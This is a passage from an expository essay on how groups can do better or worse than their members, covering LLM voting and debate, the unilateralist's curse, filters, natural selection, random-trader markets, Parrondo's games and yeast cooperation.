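Experiments also show that voting can lower accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over 64 answers from the same small model lowered its expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems in a benchmark. The result held for 151 problems set aside in advance. Voting didn't necessarily lower the average score, though. If a model is right 10% of the time on one problem and 60% on another, a large vote could lose 10 percentage points on the first and gain 40 on the second, so it would take four problems of the first kind to cancel out one of the second. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement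 in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly found that voting helped on easy questions but made no difference or did harm on hard ones.

Discussion can make errors more correlated. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answered a question separately, read each other's answers and then answered again. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. After twelve rounds, on questions where the copies had disagreed at the start, the three debaters had an effective size of only 1.02 to 1.07, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition. In debates of three rounds, accuracy rose by about one percentage point over the initial vote for two of the three models tested, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the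 control condition.

A group can do better by weighing its members' reasons instead of counting their answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate model find the points where the voters' reasoning diverged and compare the evidence there. This beat a majority vote by about 3 percentage points on average, and it recovered some correct answers that the majority had outvoted.

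### The unilateralist's curse

In many situations there is no vote, and one person can act alone. By 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose that $N$ people can each take a certain step alone, and that each wants to take it only if it would serve the common good. Each person estimates its value with a random error, and the errors are independent and average zero. If the step is in fact harmful, there is some probability $p$ that a given person will overestimate it by enough to go ahead. The probability that at least one of them does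 so is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 people it is 99.4%. If the same 20 people decide by majority vote, at least eleven would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is about one in two billion.

Bostrom and colleagues call this bias the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group, even if nobody is selfish, stupid or generally too optimistic. A majority vote depends instead on the group's middle estimate, which tends to be close to the truth when errors are independent and average zero.

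Correlated errors make a vote less reliable, but they reduce the risk of harm when anyone can act alone. If the 20 people always made the same mistakes, the chance of the harmful step would be 5%, the same as for one person.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a plan. If each of 20 people independently has a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a good proposal, it fails 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Some of these vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Requiring unanimous consent therefore prevents rash action but also blocks many good proposals.

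*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a related effect in a game played by AI models, where any player could attack and the first attack ended the game. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, to about 81%. If each player had independently started wars at the same rate as in the two-player game, the probability would have risen to about 79%, so having one more possible attacker could explain most of the increase. But this isn't quite the unilateralist's curse, because the players attacked partly out of fear of being attacked first.

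### The principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Under it, people who want to serve the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias the curse produces. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

One option is for everyone who could act to share their information and reasoning before deciding. This may resolve their disagreement, but they don't always know who else could act, and some information is dangerous to share.

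Another approach is for each person to ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one example, possible steps have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each person's estimate has an error with the same standard deviation. If only one person can act, they should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. They don't have to communicate, but each needs a rough idea of how many others could act.

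People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines for resuming it.

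A vote can still be unfair if only those able to act take part. People who thought an idea was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so the voters would be the ones who liked it. Most of the people affected may also be unable to act, so they would have no vote.

The main objection is that acting alone has often done great good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false; the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his colleagues to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers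 secret.

A list of heroes leaves out people like Thomas Austin, which is the same weakness Stove found in the Columbus argument. Some of the heroes also fall outside the model. The slaveholders who opposed Tubman were protecting their own interests, so her success is no evidence against deferring to well-meaning colleagues. The essay's stronger point is that punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming already hold people back from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done good on balance by offsetting these pressures. They argue only that it is a real bias, and that it will outweigh the pressure to conform in some settings, perhaps including modern science, which rewards originality.

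Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are designed to catch dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. His example is leaded petrol, introduced in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to control pollution.

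### The same judges under different rules

To compare the rules, imagine a village considering many proposals, nine in ten of them bad. Each good proposal it carries out gains 1 point, and each bad one loses 1. Each villager independently judges any proposal correctly 60% of the time. They are poor judges, since someone who rejected every proposal would be right 90% of the time.

| Rule | Bad proposals carried out | Good proposals carried out | Average effect per proposal |
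|---|---|---|---|
| One villager decides | 40% | 60% | −0.30 |
| Majority of 11 | 25% | 75% | −0.15 |
| Majority of 101 | 2% | 98% | +0.08 |
| At least 9 of 11 must approve | 0.6% | 12% | +0.01 |
| Any one of 11 may act alone | 99.6% | almost 100% | −0.80 |

Each villager would do net harm deciding alone, but a majority vote of 101 villagers does net good. Under majority voting, adding judges increases the harm only if they are worse than chance. With 40% accuracy, one villager would average −0.50 and a majority of 101 would average −0.88. Strong correlation between the villagers' votes would bring the large group's result closer to that of one villager, whether the judges are better or worse than chance.

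A stricter threshold helps a small group when most proposals are bad. Eleven villagers who decide by simple majority do harm, but they achieve a very small gain if nine must approve. Li and Hai prove that a committee should require more approvals as bad proposals become more common or more harmful. In their tests, choosing thresholds this way reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Most of that reduction came from taking into account how much harm wrong decisions do, and a smaller part from allowing for correlated errors.

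When anyone can act alone, adding villagers increases the harm, even though each is right more often than wrong. This result depends on step 1, the premise that most possible actions are harmful. If nine proposals in ten were good, the same eleven villagers acting alone would average +0.80, compared with +0.50 for a single decision-maker.

Under either rule, the harm has a limit if the number of proposals stays the same. Once the village is carrying out every bad proposal, another foolish villager can't make things worse. The total harm can keep growing with the population only if the newcomers bring new proposals or have new things to damage.

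## How a filter can turn mostly harmful actions into a gain

Even newcomers whose proposals are mostly bad can be worth having if a filter stops most of the bad proposals and keeps the good ones.

Suppose that 1% of a population's actions add 100 points each and the other 99% subtract 10. Without a filter, the average effect is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −8.9. A filter that keeps every good action and stops 95% of the bad ones raises the average to 1 − 0.05 × 9.9, or about +0.5. A thousand actions would lose 8,900 points without the filter and gain about 505 with it, and two thousand would gain about 1,010.

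### How selective the filter has to be

Let $q$ be the share of actions that are good, $G$ their average gain and $L$ the average loss from the others. If a share $g$ of the good actions and a share $b$ of the bad ones get through the filter, the average effect is

$$E=q\,g\,G-(1-q)\,b\,L,$$

which is positive when

$$\frac{g}{b}>\frac{(1-q)L}{qG}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 9.9, so a good action must be at least 9.9 times as likely to pass the filter as a bad one. If every good action passes, the benefits equal the harms when the filter stops about 90% of the bad ones.

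| Filter | Average effect per action |
|---|---|
| None | −8.9 |
| Stops 95% of all actions, good and bad alike | −0.4 |
| Keeps all the good, stops 80% of the bad | −1.0 |
| Keeps half the good, stops 95% of the bad | 0.0 |
| Keeps all the good, stops 95% of the bad | +0.5 |
| Keeps all the good, stops all the bad | +1.0 |

A filter that passes good and bad actions at the same rate reduces the harm but never turns it into a gain. A filter that blocks nearly all good actions can still produce a small gain, because the sign of the net effect depends only on the ratio $g/b$. For example, a filter that passes 1 in 100 good actions and 1 in 2,000 bad ones is as selective as the filter in the fifth row.

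Some filters act on repetition instead of first attempts. Suppose people can try any action once but repeat only the successes. On average, they lose 990 points from 99 failures for each success they find. If they use the successful action ten times, they gain 1,000 points, and every further use adds to the net gain.

### Testing costs, early damage and irreversible harm

The half-point margin in the main example is easy to lose. The filter has to examine about a hundred actions for each good one it finds, so if each test subtracts more than about 0.5 points, the tests together subtract more than the whole gain.

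If the filter works by reversing bad actions after people have tried them, those actions also do some damage first. With a testing cost of $c$ per action and early damage of $d$ per reversed action, the average effect is

$$E\approx0.505-c-0.94\,d,$$

because the filter reverses about 94% of all actions. Even with free tests, the gain disappears if a bad action does more than about 5% of its full harm before somebody reverses it. Small trials help to limit this damage, like the cook in the soup example who let visitors season only a cupful.

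Too many actors can also overwhelm a filter. Suppose the filter can test a thousand actions a day, and any others go ahead untested. The thousand tested actions gain 505 points in total, and each extra one loses 8.9 points, so 57 extra actions a day would turn the gain into a loss. A rule that untested actions must wait would prevent this, but only if somebody can enforce it.

Reversing harmful actions works only when the harm can be undone. Nobody could remove Thomas Austin's rabbits once they had spread across Australia. If one action in ten thousand does permanent damage worth 10,000 points, and people can discover the danger only by trying it, these rare actions do an average of 1 point of harm per action, twice what the filter gains.

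The outcome is worse still if an accident can end the whole process. Suppose each action has a one in a thousand chance of wiping out everything gained so far and preventing any further gains. The expected gain after $n$ actions is then $0.505\,n\times0.999^n$. This is about 186 points after a thousand actions, but only 17 after five thousand, because by then the accident has almost certainly happened. Beyond the first thousand, more actions reduce the expected gain. To avoid this, the filter has to block the dangerous actions before anybody tries them, which requires much more foresight than noticing a failure afterwards.

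### Natural selection as a filter

Natural selection is the best-known filter that works without anyone's judgement. *E. coli* bacteria get about three harmful random insertions for every beneficial one, yet they adapt. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* quotes the geneticist James Crow, who concluded that "the overall impact of the mutation process must be deleterious" because harmful mutations predominate. His conclusion applies to mutations before selection acts on them.

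A new mutation starts in one individual. If it helps its carriers to reproduce, they tend to leave more descendants, and it may eventually spread to the whole population. If it harms them, it usually dies out. Chance also matters, because a carrier of a good mutation may die young and a carrier of a bad one may have a large family. In a population of $N$ individuals with two copies of each gene, a mutation that changes fitness (success in reproduction) by a proportion $s$ per copy spreads to everyone with probability

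$$\frac{1-e^{-s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

This formula is for a standard model in which individuals die and are replaced one at a time. For mutations that raise or lower fitness by 0.1%, it gives these results:

| Population | Chance that a helpful mutation spreads | Chance that a harmful one spreads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 181 | 1 in 221 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 865 | 1 in 6,400 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 485 billion | 485 million |

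Selection therefore loses 999 of every 1,000 helpful mutations of this size, even in the largest of these populations. But there it is far more likely to keep a helpful mutation than a harmful one, while in a population of 100 it barely favors the helpful ones. If harmful mutations were a hundred times as common as helpful ones, and all of them changed fitness by 0.1%, a population would need about 2,300 members for the gains to balance the losses.

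Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) made this calculation with a more realistic spread of effects in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*. They also assumed a hundred harmful mutations for each beneficial one, but took the sizes of the harmful effects from human genetic data. The break-even population size was about 3,700, above which fitness rises even though 99% of the mutations are harmful. When they added a changing environment that would lower fitness by 10% over about 6,000 generations, the break-even size rose to about 4,700.

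Harmful mutations still spread while a population is adapting. *The inevitability of unconditionally deleterious substitutions during adaptation*, by McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), analyses a model in which the fitness of each new mutant is drawn at random, regardless of the population's present fitness. They proved that for some populations below their long-run average fitness, the next mutation to spread lowers fitness on average. Each harmful mutation has very little chance of spreading, but there are so many of them that one often spreads before a beneficial one does. Fitness eventually rises because a population tends to keep a very good variant for a long time.

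These gains in fitness are not necessarily gains in total welfare, because many organisms that carry harmful mutations die early or have no offspring. In a welfare calculation, these losses count as damage done before selection removes the mutations, but the fitness of later generations doesn't include them.

### Mutational meltdown

When selection is too weak, harmful mutations build up and the population can die out. Biologists call this *mutational meltdown*. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, modelled it for populations that reproduce without mixing their genes, with RNA viruses in mind. In their model every mutation is harmful, and the process has three phases:

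1. The population grows to the limit that its environment can support, while mutations accumulate.
2. By chance, the individuals with the fewest mutations leave no equally good descendants. Their level of fitness is then lost for good, and the same thing happens to the next-best group. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, because it turns only one way.
3. The average individual no longer replaces itself. The population shrinks at an accelerating rate until nobody is left.

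If each individual starts with an average of two offspring and each mutation lowers that number by 0.5%, the third phase begins when the average individual carries about 138 mutations. From that point, a population of 1,000 would die out in about 53 generations if each individual gained one new mutation per generation.

Moderately harmful mutations caused the fastest extinctions. Selection removed very harmful mutations quickly because their carriers left few descendants, and very mild ones could accumulate for a long time without much effect. Moderately harmful ones got past selection and still did enough damage to matter. A filter that reliably stops disasters can therefore still fail if it keeps letting moderate mistakes through.

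The mutation rate affected the time to extinction more than the size of the population did. For one set of conditions, doubling the mutation rate cut that time by slightly more than half, whereas the time grew only slowly as the population limit rose. Some antiviral drugs, such as favipiravir and molnupiravir, may work by speeding up mutation in the virus. But the extra mutations may include one that helps the virus survive, and researchers have already seen possible resistance to favipiravir in influenza viruses.

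Experimental evidence of meltdown is harder to interpret. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* describes lines of a single-celled organism that experimenters repeatedly reduced to very small numbers, which weakens selection. An average of 1.25 lines died out at each reduction, in a pattern typical of meltdown. But these organisms can gain or lose whole chromosomes when they divide, which probably explains why the lines died out so quickly better than ordinary mutations alone.

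### Markets of random traders

Markets can filter actions by letting people refuse trades. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much intelligence this filtering requires by replacing human traders with programs that named random prices. Six buyers and six sellers traded units of an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost.

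They traded in a *double auction*, where buyers make bids and sellers name asking prices. The highest bid and the lowest asking price take priority, and a trade happens when that bid equals or exceeds that asking price. One group of programs chose prices at random, up to 200. Another group also chose at random, but a buyer could never bid more than the unit's value and a seller could never ask less than its cost.

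The measure of success was *allocative efficiency*, which is the traders' total profit as a share of the highest total possible. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the averages:

| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, with no other restriction | 78.3% |
| Random, but barred from loss-making trades | 98.7% |
| Human | 97.6% |

When barred from trading at a loss, random programs did slightly better than people. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can produce "aggregate rationality not only from individual rationality but also from individual irrationality".

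The unrestricted programs still achieved 78.3% of the possible gain, so they were not net harmful. A foolish price alone does not lower the total gain, because one trader gains what the other loses. A trade lowers the total only if the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's value.

Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers' costs for five units are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Most of the possible trades (15 of the 25 ways to pair a buyer's unit with a seller's) produce a gain, and a random pair gains 1 point on average.

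The bar on losses matters more if we raise every cost by 4. Now 19 of the 25 pairs lower the total, and a random pair loses 3 points on average. But if the price $p$ is never below the seller's cost $c$ or above the buyer's value $v$, then

$$c\le p\le v,$$

so $v-c$ cannot be negative. The bar stops all 19 harmful trades and leaves only the six that produce a gain.

Avoiding losses isn't enough for high efficiency. With Tubaro's original numbers, the traders could pair 10 with 9, 8 with 7 and so on, gaining 1 point each time. Nobody would lose, but the total would be only 5 out of a possible 15. To reach 15, they would have to pair 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5, and leave the other units unsold.

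The auction's rules make better pairings more likely, because buyers with high values tend to make high bids. Suppose one item is for sale at no cost. One buyer values it at 1 and a huge crowd of others value it at $\beta$, which is less than 1. If a lottery decides who gets it, somebody in the crowd almost certainly wins and the efficiency is about $\beta$, which can be close to zero. If everyone instead bids a random amount up to their own value and the highest bid wins, the crowd's best bid will be very close to $\beta$. The first buyer beats it with probability $1-\beta$, so the expected efficiency is

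$$(1-\beta)\times1+\beta\times\beta=1-\beta+\beta^2.$$

This is lowest, at 75%, when $\beta$ is one half. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) gives the same minimum for a market with binding bids and priority for the best price. The minimum rises to 81% when sellers also name prices and there are repeated rounds.

Repeated attempts greatly increase efficiency. In Gode and Sunder's market, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices, so the remaining traders could try again with new random prices. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated 200 random traders who never accepted losses. Average efficiency was 91.0% with this rule and 49.7% when each trader could name a price only once.

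### Were the traders really mindless?

Gode and Sunder described the bar on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposed. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a budget limits what people can pay, not what they would be wise to pay. An auctioneer can stop a buyer with £100 from bidding £150. But if that buyer values the item at £60, the auctioneer has no reason to forbid a bid of £80 and usually cannot know that it is too high. Only the buyer can apply that limit. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore treat this limit as part of the traders' rationality, and Tubaro likewise concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence.

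This criticism seems right, and Sunder later largely concedes it by assuming that traders have "the judgment to avoid losses". The skill is modest, since a trader needs to know only what a unit is worth to them. But poor judges lack this skill, according to step 2 of the five-step argument. In Cipolla's terms, no completed trade under this rule can be stupid, because neither party loses.

The filter also checks only whether the two people trading would lose. Gjerstad and Shachat cite a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter that random trading without losses eventually reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The theorem assumes that trades don't affect outsiders. If a factory sells cheap paint and empties its waste into a river, both buyer and seller may gain from every tin, so the filter allows the sale however much harm the waste does downstream.

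Random traders also do badly when a sale can't be judged separately from other sales. Duffy describes experiments by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox in which sellers paid a large cost to enter the market, so their cost per unit depended on how many units they sold. People were much less efficient in this market than in the simpler one, and random traders were even less efficient.

Researchers also dispute whether random traders' prices converge. Gjerstad and Shachat deny that they do, and in their comparison these prices varied about five times as much as human traders' prices. Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. This weakens the claim that random traders behave like a normal market, but it matters less for total welfare, since a price divides the gain from a trade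 without changing its size.

### A parliament with members chosen by lot

A parliament can filter its members' proposals by voting on them. Pluchino, Garofalo and colleagues (2011), in *Accidental Politicians*, simulated a parliament with 500 members. Each member's place on the Cipolla diagram sets the personal advantage and social value of that member's proposals, both between −1 and 1.

Party members vote for everything their own party proposes and judge other proposals by a shared party standard. Independent members, chosen at random from the whole diagram, vote for a proposal only if it is at least as good for society as their own proposals and offers them at least as much personal advantage. The personal advantage of each proposal is a random number that differs from voter to voter. A proposal needs 251 votes to pass.

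Pluchino and colleagues ran 100 simulated legislatures with 1,000 proposals each. When two parties split the seats 60% to 40%, with no independents, about 70% of proposals passed, and their average social value was 0.05. When all the members were independents, about 2% passed, and their average social value was 0.89.

The second parliament is so strict because of how its members vote. If a proposal has social value $y$, a share $(1+y)/2$ of independents have lower social standards than that. About half of those see enough personal advantage in it, so the expected share of votes in favour is

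$$\frac{1+y}{4}.$$

Even a perfect proposal gets only half the votes on average, so an excellent one still needs some luck to pass. If the independents ignored personal advantage, the share would be $(1+y)/2$, and nearly all proposals with positive social value would pass. About half of all proposals would then become law, with an average value of 0.5.

Pluchino and colleagues scored each parliament by multiplying the percentage of proposals it passed by the average social value of those proposals. The average score was 0.57 when all members belonged to parties and 1.78 when all were independents. A parliament that passed every good proposal and no bad ones would score about 25, so both kinds achieved only a small part of the possible benefit.

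The best mixture had 140 independents and 360 party members, with the party seats still split 60 to 40, so the larger party had 216 seats. A proposal of average social value, which is zero, attracts about a quarter of the independents, or 35 votes, which brings the larger party to exactly the 251 votes needed. The larger party can still pass its own proposals, but only with some independent support, and it can help good independent proposals pass. According to Biondo, Pluchino and Rapisarda (2012), in *The beneficial role of random strategies in social and financial systems*, the results start to change noticeably above 84 independents, because the larger party then loses its absolute majority.

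The same reasoning gives a formula for the best number of independents. In a parliament of $N$ members where the larger party has a share $P$ of the party seats, it is

$$\frac{4NP-2N-4}{4P-1}.$$

For a 51–49 split the formula gives about 15, and the simulations peaked at 20. For an 80–20 split it gives 271, and the simulations peaked at 280.

These results depend on the strong assumption that every member and party correctly recognises the social value of every proposal. Members and parties differ only in their standards and in what benefits them personally. If the independents' estimates of social value were pure guesses, the laws they passed would have an average social value of about zero. Condorcet's theorem has a similar limit, since a large vote helps only when voters tend to be right.

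The model may also make parties look worse than real ones are, because it places each party at random on the diagram, so a party with harmful policies is as likely to win the most seats as one with good policies. About half of the proposals have positive social value, so they are not mostly harmful. The simulation therefore supports the narrower claim that randomly chosen members can improve a parliament if they judge proposals accurately and independently of the parties.

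### Who gets the credit for a filtered gain?

One objection to all these cases is that the gain belongs to the filter. A population that loses 8.9 points per action without a filter is still choosing badly when somebody else stops its mistakes. We can test this by treating the population and the filter in the opening example as two members of a group, and ignoring the cost of the filter:

| Measure | Population | Filter |
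|---|---|---|
| Standalone effect | −8.9 | 0 |
| Marginal effect | +0.5 | +9.4 |
| Shapley value | −4.2 | +4.7 |

The Shapley values support the objection, since the filter's share is positive and the population's is negative. But with the filter in place, the population's marginal effect is positive, because without the population the filter would have nothing to work on and the gain of half a point per action would disappear. So the filter can deserve the credit, and we should still keep the population as long as the filter is working.

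Biology offers good evidence that filters need variation. As a population shrinks, selection lets through more harmful mutations, but fewer beneficial ones also arise for it to keep. Mawass and colleagues call this shortage *mutational drought*. In a stable environment, near the population size at which the gains and harms from mutations break even, a small fall in population reduced the gains 85% as much as it increased the harms. Even slow environmental change could make the shortage of beneficial mutations the bigger problem.

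In evolution, too, it is hard to treat the population and the filter as separate contributors. Selection is more accurate in a larger population, so additional members improve the filter as well as supplying more variation. In the simulated parliament, the independent members both make proposals and vote on them. Duffy thinks asking whether institutions or people deserve the credit for efficient markets "seems misplaced", because people create the institutions. But the question still matters when a few careful people design the rules and many careless people act under them, because if the rules failed, the careless majority might not be able to replace them.

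Numbers alone don't supply variation, since 300 people who all copy the same action give the filter only one action to judge.

A filter also doesn't need its variation to come from people who are nearly always wrong. If the population had good ideas 10% of the time instead of 1%, the same filter would produce a gain of about 9.6 points per action instead of 0.5. When the filter can test only a limited number of actions, each poor proposal may take the place of a better one. A population can then lower the total by crowding out more capable people, even if its filtered actions are better than nothing.

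## Groups that gain from members who do harm

Even without a filter, when every bad action takes full effect, a group can gain if one member's action changes the value of another's. The two halves of the footbridge were an obvious case. The source of the gain is harder to see in gambling games, yeast and human puzzle-solvers.

### Two losing games that win together

In 1996 the physicist Juan Parrondo devised two gambling games that each lose the player money when played alone, but can make money when the player switches between them. *Brownian motion and gambling* (Parrondo and Dinís, 2014) sets out the rules. The player bets one euro per turn against a casino, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that tilts the odds in the casino's favour.

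- In game A, the player wins with probability $1/2-\epsilon$.
- In game B, the player tosses a "bad coin" if their capital is a multiple of three, and wins with probability $1/10-\epsilon$. Otherwise they toss a "good coin" and win with probability $3/4-\epsilon$.

Game A clearly loses. Game B looks as if it should win, because only one number in three is a multiple of three, and a player who tossed the bad coin a third of the time would win about 53% of turns.

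But game B keeps bringing the capital back to multiples of three. A player with 9 euros will probably lose with the bad coin and have 8, then probably win with the good coin and have 9 again. Because of this bouncing, the player tosses the bad coin 5/13 of the time, or 38%. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the chance of winning is then

$$\frac{5}{13}\times\frac{1}{10}+\frac{8}{13}\times\frac{3}{4}=\frac12.$$

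Game B is therefore exactly fair when $\epsilon$ is zero, and any positive $\epsilon$ makes it a losing game.

When the player chooses between the games at random each turn, game A breaks up the bouncing, because it moves the capital up or down almost equally often, whatever its value. The capital is now a multiple of three only about 35% of the time, so the player tosses the good coin more often when game B comes up. With $\epsilon$ at 0.005, fifty turns of A still lose half a euro on average, but fifty turns of B now gain about 2.1 euros.

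The same method gives the long-run results of other ways of choosing:

| How the player chooses | Average change in capital over 100 turns |
|---|---|
| Always A | −1.0 |
| Always B | −0.9 |
| Strict turns: A, B, A, B | −0.7 |
| At random, with equal chances | +1.6 |
| Repeating A, B, B | +5.7 |
| A if the capital is a multiple of three, otherwise B | +31.4 |

Switching is not enough by itself, because a player who strictly alternates between the games still loses. Choosing at random also stops winning once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.013. A player who checks their capital before each turn does about twenty times as well as one who chooses at random, so choosing at random is worthwhile only for a player who can't check.

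Both games have a negative standalone effect, but each has a positive marginal effect in the random mixture, because dropping either one would turn the gain into a loss. Game A never makes money in its own turns and helps only by improving the odds in game B's turns.

Losing games can combine to produce a gain only if at least one of them is favourable in some situation, as game B is whenever the player tosses the good coin. If every game lost at every level of capital, each turn would lower the expected total and no order of play could produce a gain. Shu and Wang (2014), in *Beyond Parrondo's Paradox*, simulated a version in which both of game B's coins were losing coins, and the mixture lost too. Similarly, interaction can't produce a collective gain in a population whose members lower the total whatever the others have done.

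The games also leave out the casino, which loses every euro the player wins. If we count the casino, total welfare stays the same. The games model collective benefit only if the casino stands for something whose losses don't matter, such as a source of energy in the environment.

### Sharing and voting among many players

The physicist Raúl Toral, in *Capital Redistribution Brings Wealth by Parrondo's Paradox*, replaced game A with gifts. Toral simulated 200 players, and each turn a randomly chosen player had an equal chance of playing game B or giving one euro to another random player. A gift leaves the total unchanged and game B loses money, yet the players' total capital grew. With Toral's $\epsilon$ of 0.01, players who only play game B lose about 1.7 euros each over 100 turns, while players who also make gifts gain about 2. The gifts shuffle the players' capital, as game A did, so players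 toss the bad coin less often. The total also grew when gifts went only from richer players to poorer neighbours, though by less.

The gifts do no net harm, because the giver loses one euro and somebody else gains one. In Cipolla's terms, the giver is "helpless" and exactly on the diagonal, where losses equal gains. Game B is the only losing part.

In another version, from Toral's *Cooperative Parrondo's Games*, a player's odds in game B depended on how the two neighbours had done in their latest games. The player was certain to win if both had lost, had a 16% chance if only one had lost, and had a 70% chance if both had won. Players lost money when they played only this game, but made money when they mixed it with a fair coin toss, and even when the coin was slightly unfavourable.

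Gifts can raise a group's total capital while making the givers poorer. Zappalà, Pluchino and Rapisarda (2014), in *Selective altruism in collective games*, simulated 10,000 players, some of whom alternated between gifts and game B while the others only played game B. The group's capital grew once about 20% of players were givers, but the givers lost money until about 95% were. Below that level they would have done better to keep their money, but if everyone had kept their money, everyone would have lost. In the simulation, givers could avoid these losses by giving only to other givers.

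Players can also lose the benefit by voting. In *Inefficiency of voting in Parrondo games* (Dinís and Parrondo, 2014), the players vote each turn on which game they will all play, and the majority wins. Each player votes for the game with the better odds on their own next turn, so those whose capital is a multiple of three vote for A, to avoid the bad coin in B, and the rest vote for B.

In a large group, however, B soon wins every vote. Repeated play of B brings the share of players whose capital is a multiple of three towards 38%, and A wins the vote only if that share reaches one half. The players therefore keep playing a losing game, whereas choosing the game at random, or repeating A, B, B, would make them all richer on average.

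Small groups do well with voting because chance sometimes gives A a majority at a useful moment. This requires the share of votes for A to be 11.5 percentage points above its average. That share typically varies by about 15 points among 10 players, but by only 1.5 points among 1,000. In the simulations, voting became a losing strategy between 50 and 100 players. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply because the group's success depends on which game leaves it in the best position for later turns, and the voters aren't trying to judge that.

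A central planner can make the same mistake. In *Optimal strategies in collective Parrondo games*, Dinis and Parrondo considered a planner who knows everyone's capital and always picks the game with the higher average return on the next turn. This strategy also loses in the long run. They compare the planner to the owner of a factory whose productivity falls while it operates and recovers while it rests. If the owner runs the factory whenever it can produce anything, output soon falls to almost nothing. Switching it on and off to keep it at half its full productivity yields a steady output.

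*"Illusion of control" in Minority and Parrondo Games* (2007) describes a rule of this kind for choosing between two games. The rule turned the group's gain into a loss larger than either game produces alone.

### Yeast that live off their neighbours

Most wild strains of yeast secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose (table sugar) into glucose and fructose, which yeast use more efficiently. About one strain in ten doesn't. Biologists call these strains "cheats" because they eat the glucose that their neighbours release without spending resources to make the enzyme.

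MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, first measured the disadvantage of making the enzyme. When producers and cheats competed for glucose with no sucrose present, the enzyme was useless and the cheats had a 4% advantage. On sucrose, producers alone grew at 0.56 doublings an hour and cheats alone at 0.46.

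They then spread about 120,000 cells on each sucrose plate, varying the starting share of producers from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. After the sugar ran out, they counted the cells. The final population was largest on plates that started with a mixture of producers and non-producers, and a humped curve fitted the counts better than a straight line.

Their model of yeast metabolism gives three reasons, all of which have to hold:

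- **Waste when food is plentiful.** Yeast grow quickly on abundant glucose but get less growth from each molecule. Producers alone release a large, brief burst of glucose. With some cheats among them, the burst is smaller and lasts longer.
- **Poor information.** Producers adjust their output to the amount of glucose, not sucrose, so they keep making the enzyme after there is no sucrose left to split.
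- **Uneven mixing.** Producers and cheats live in patches, so they don't share the glucose equally.

MacLean and colleagues tested two of these conditions in the laboratory. At a very low sucrose level, where the waste nearly disappears, cheats no longer raised the final population. Cheats also gave no measurable benefit in well-shaken flasks, where the cells mixed evenly. The second condition was harder to test in living yeast, but in the model, a population without cheats did best when producers responded to sucrose instead.

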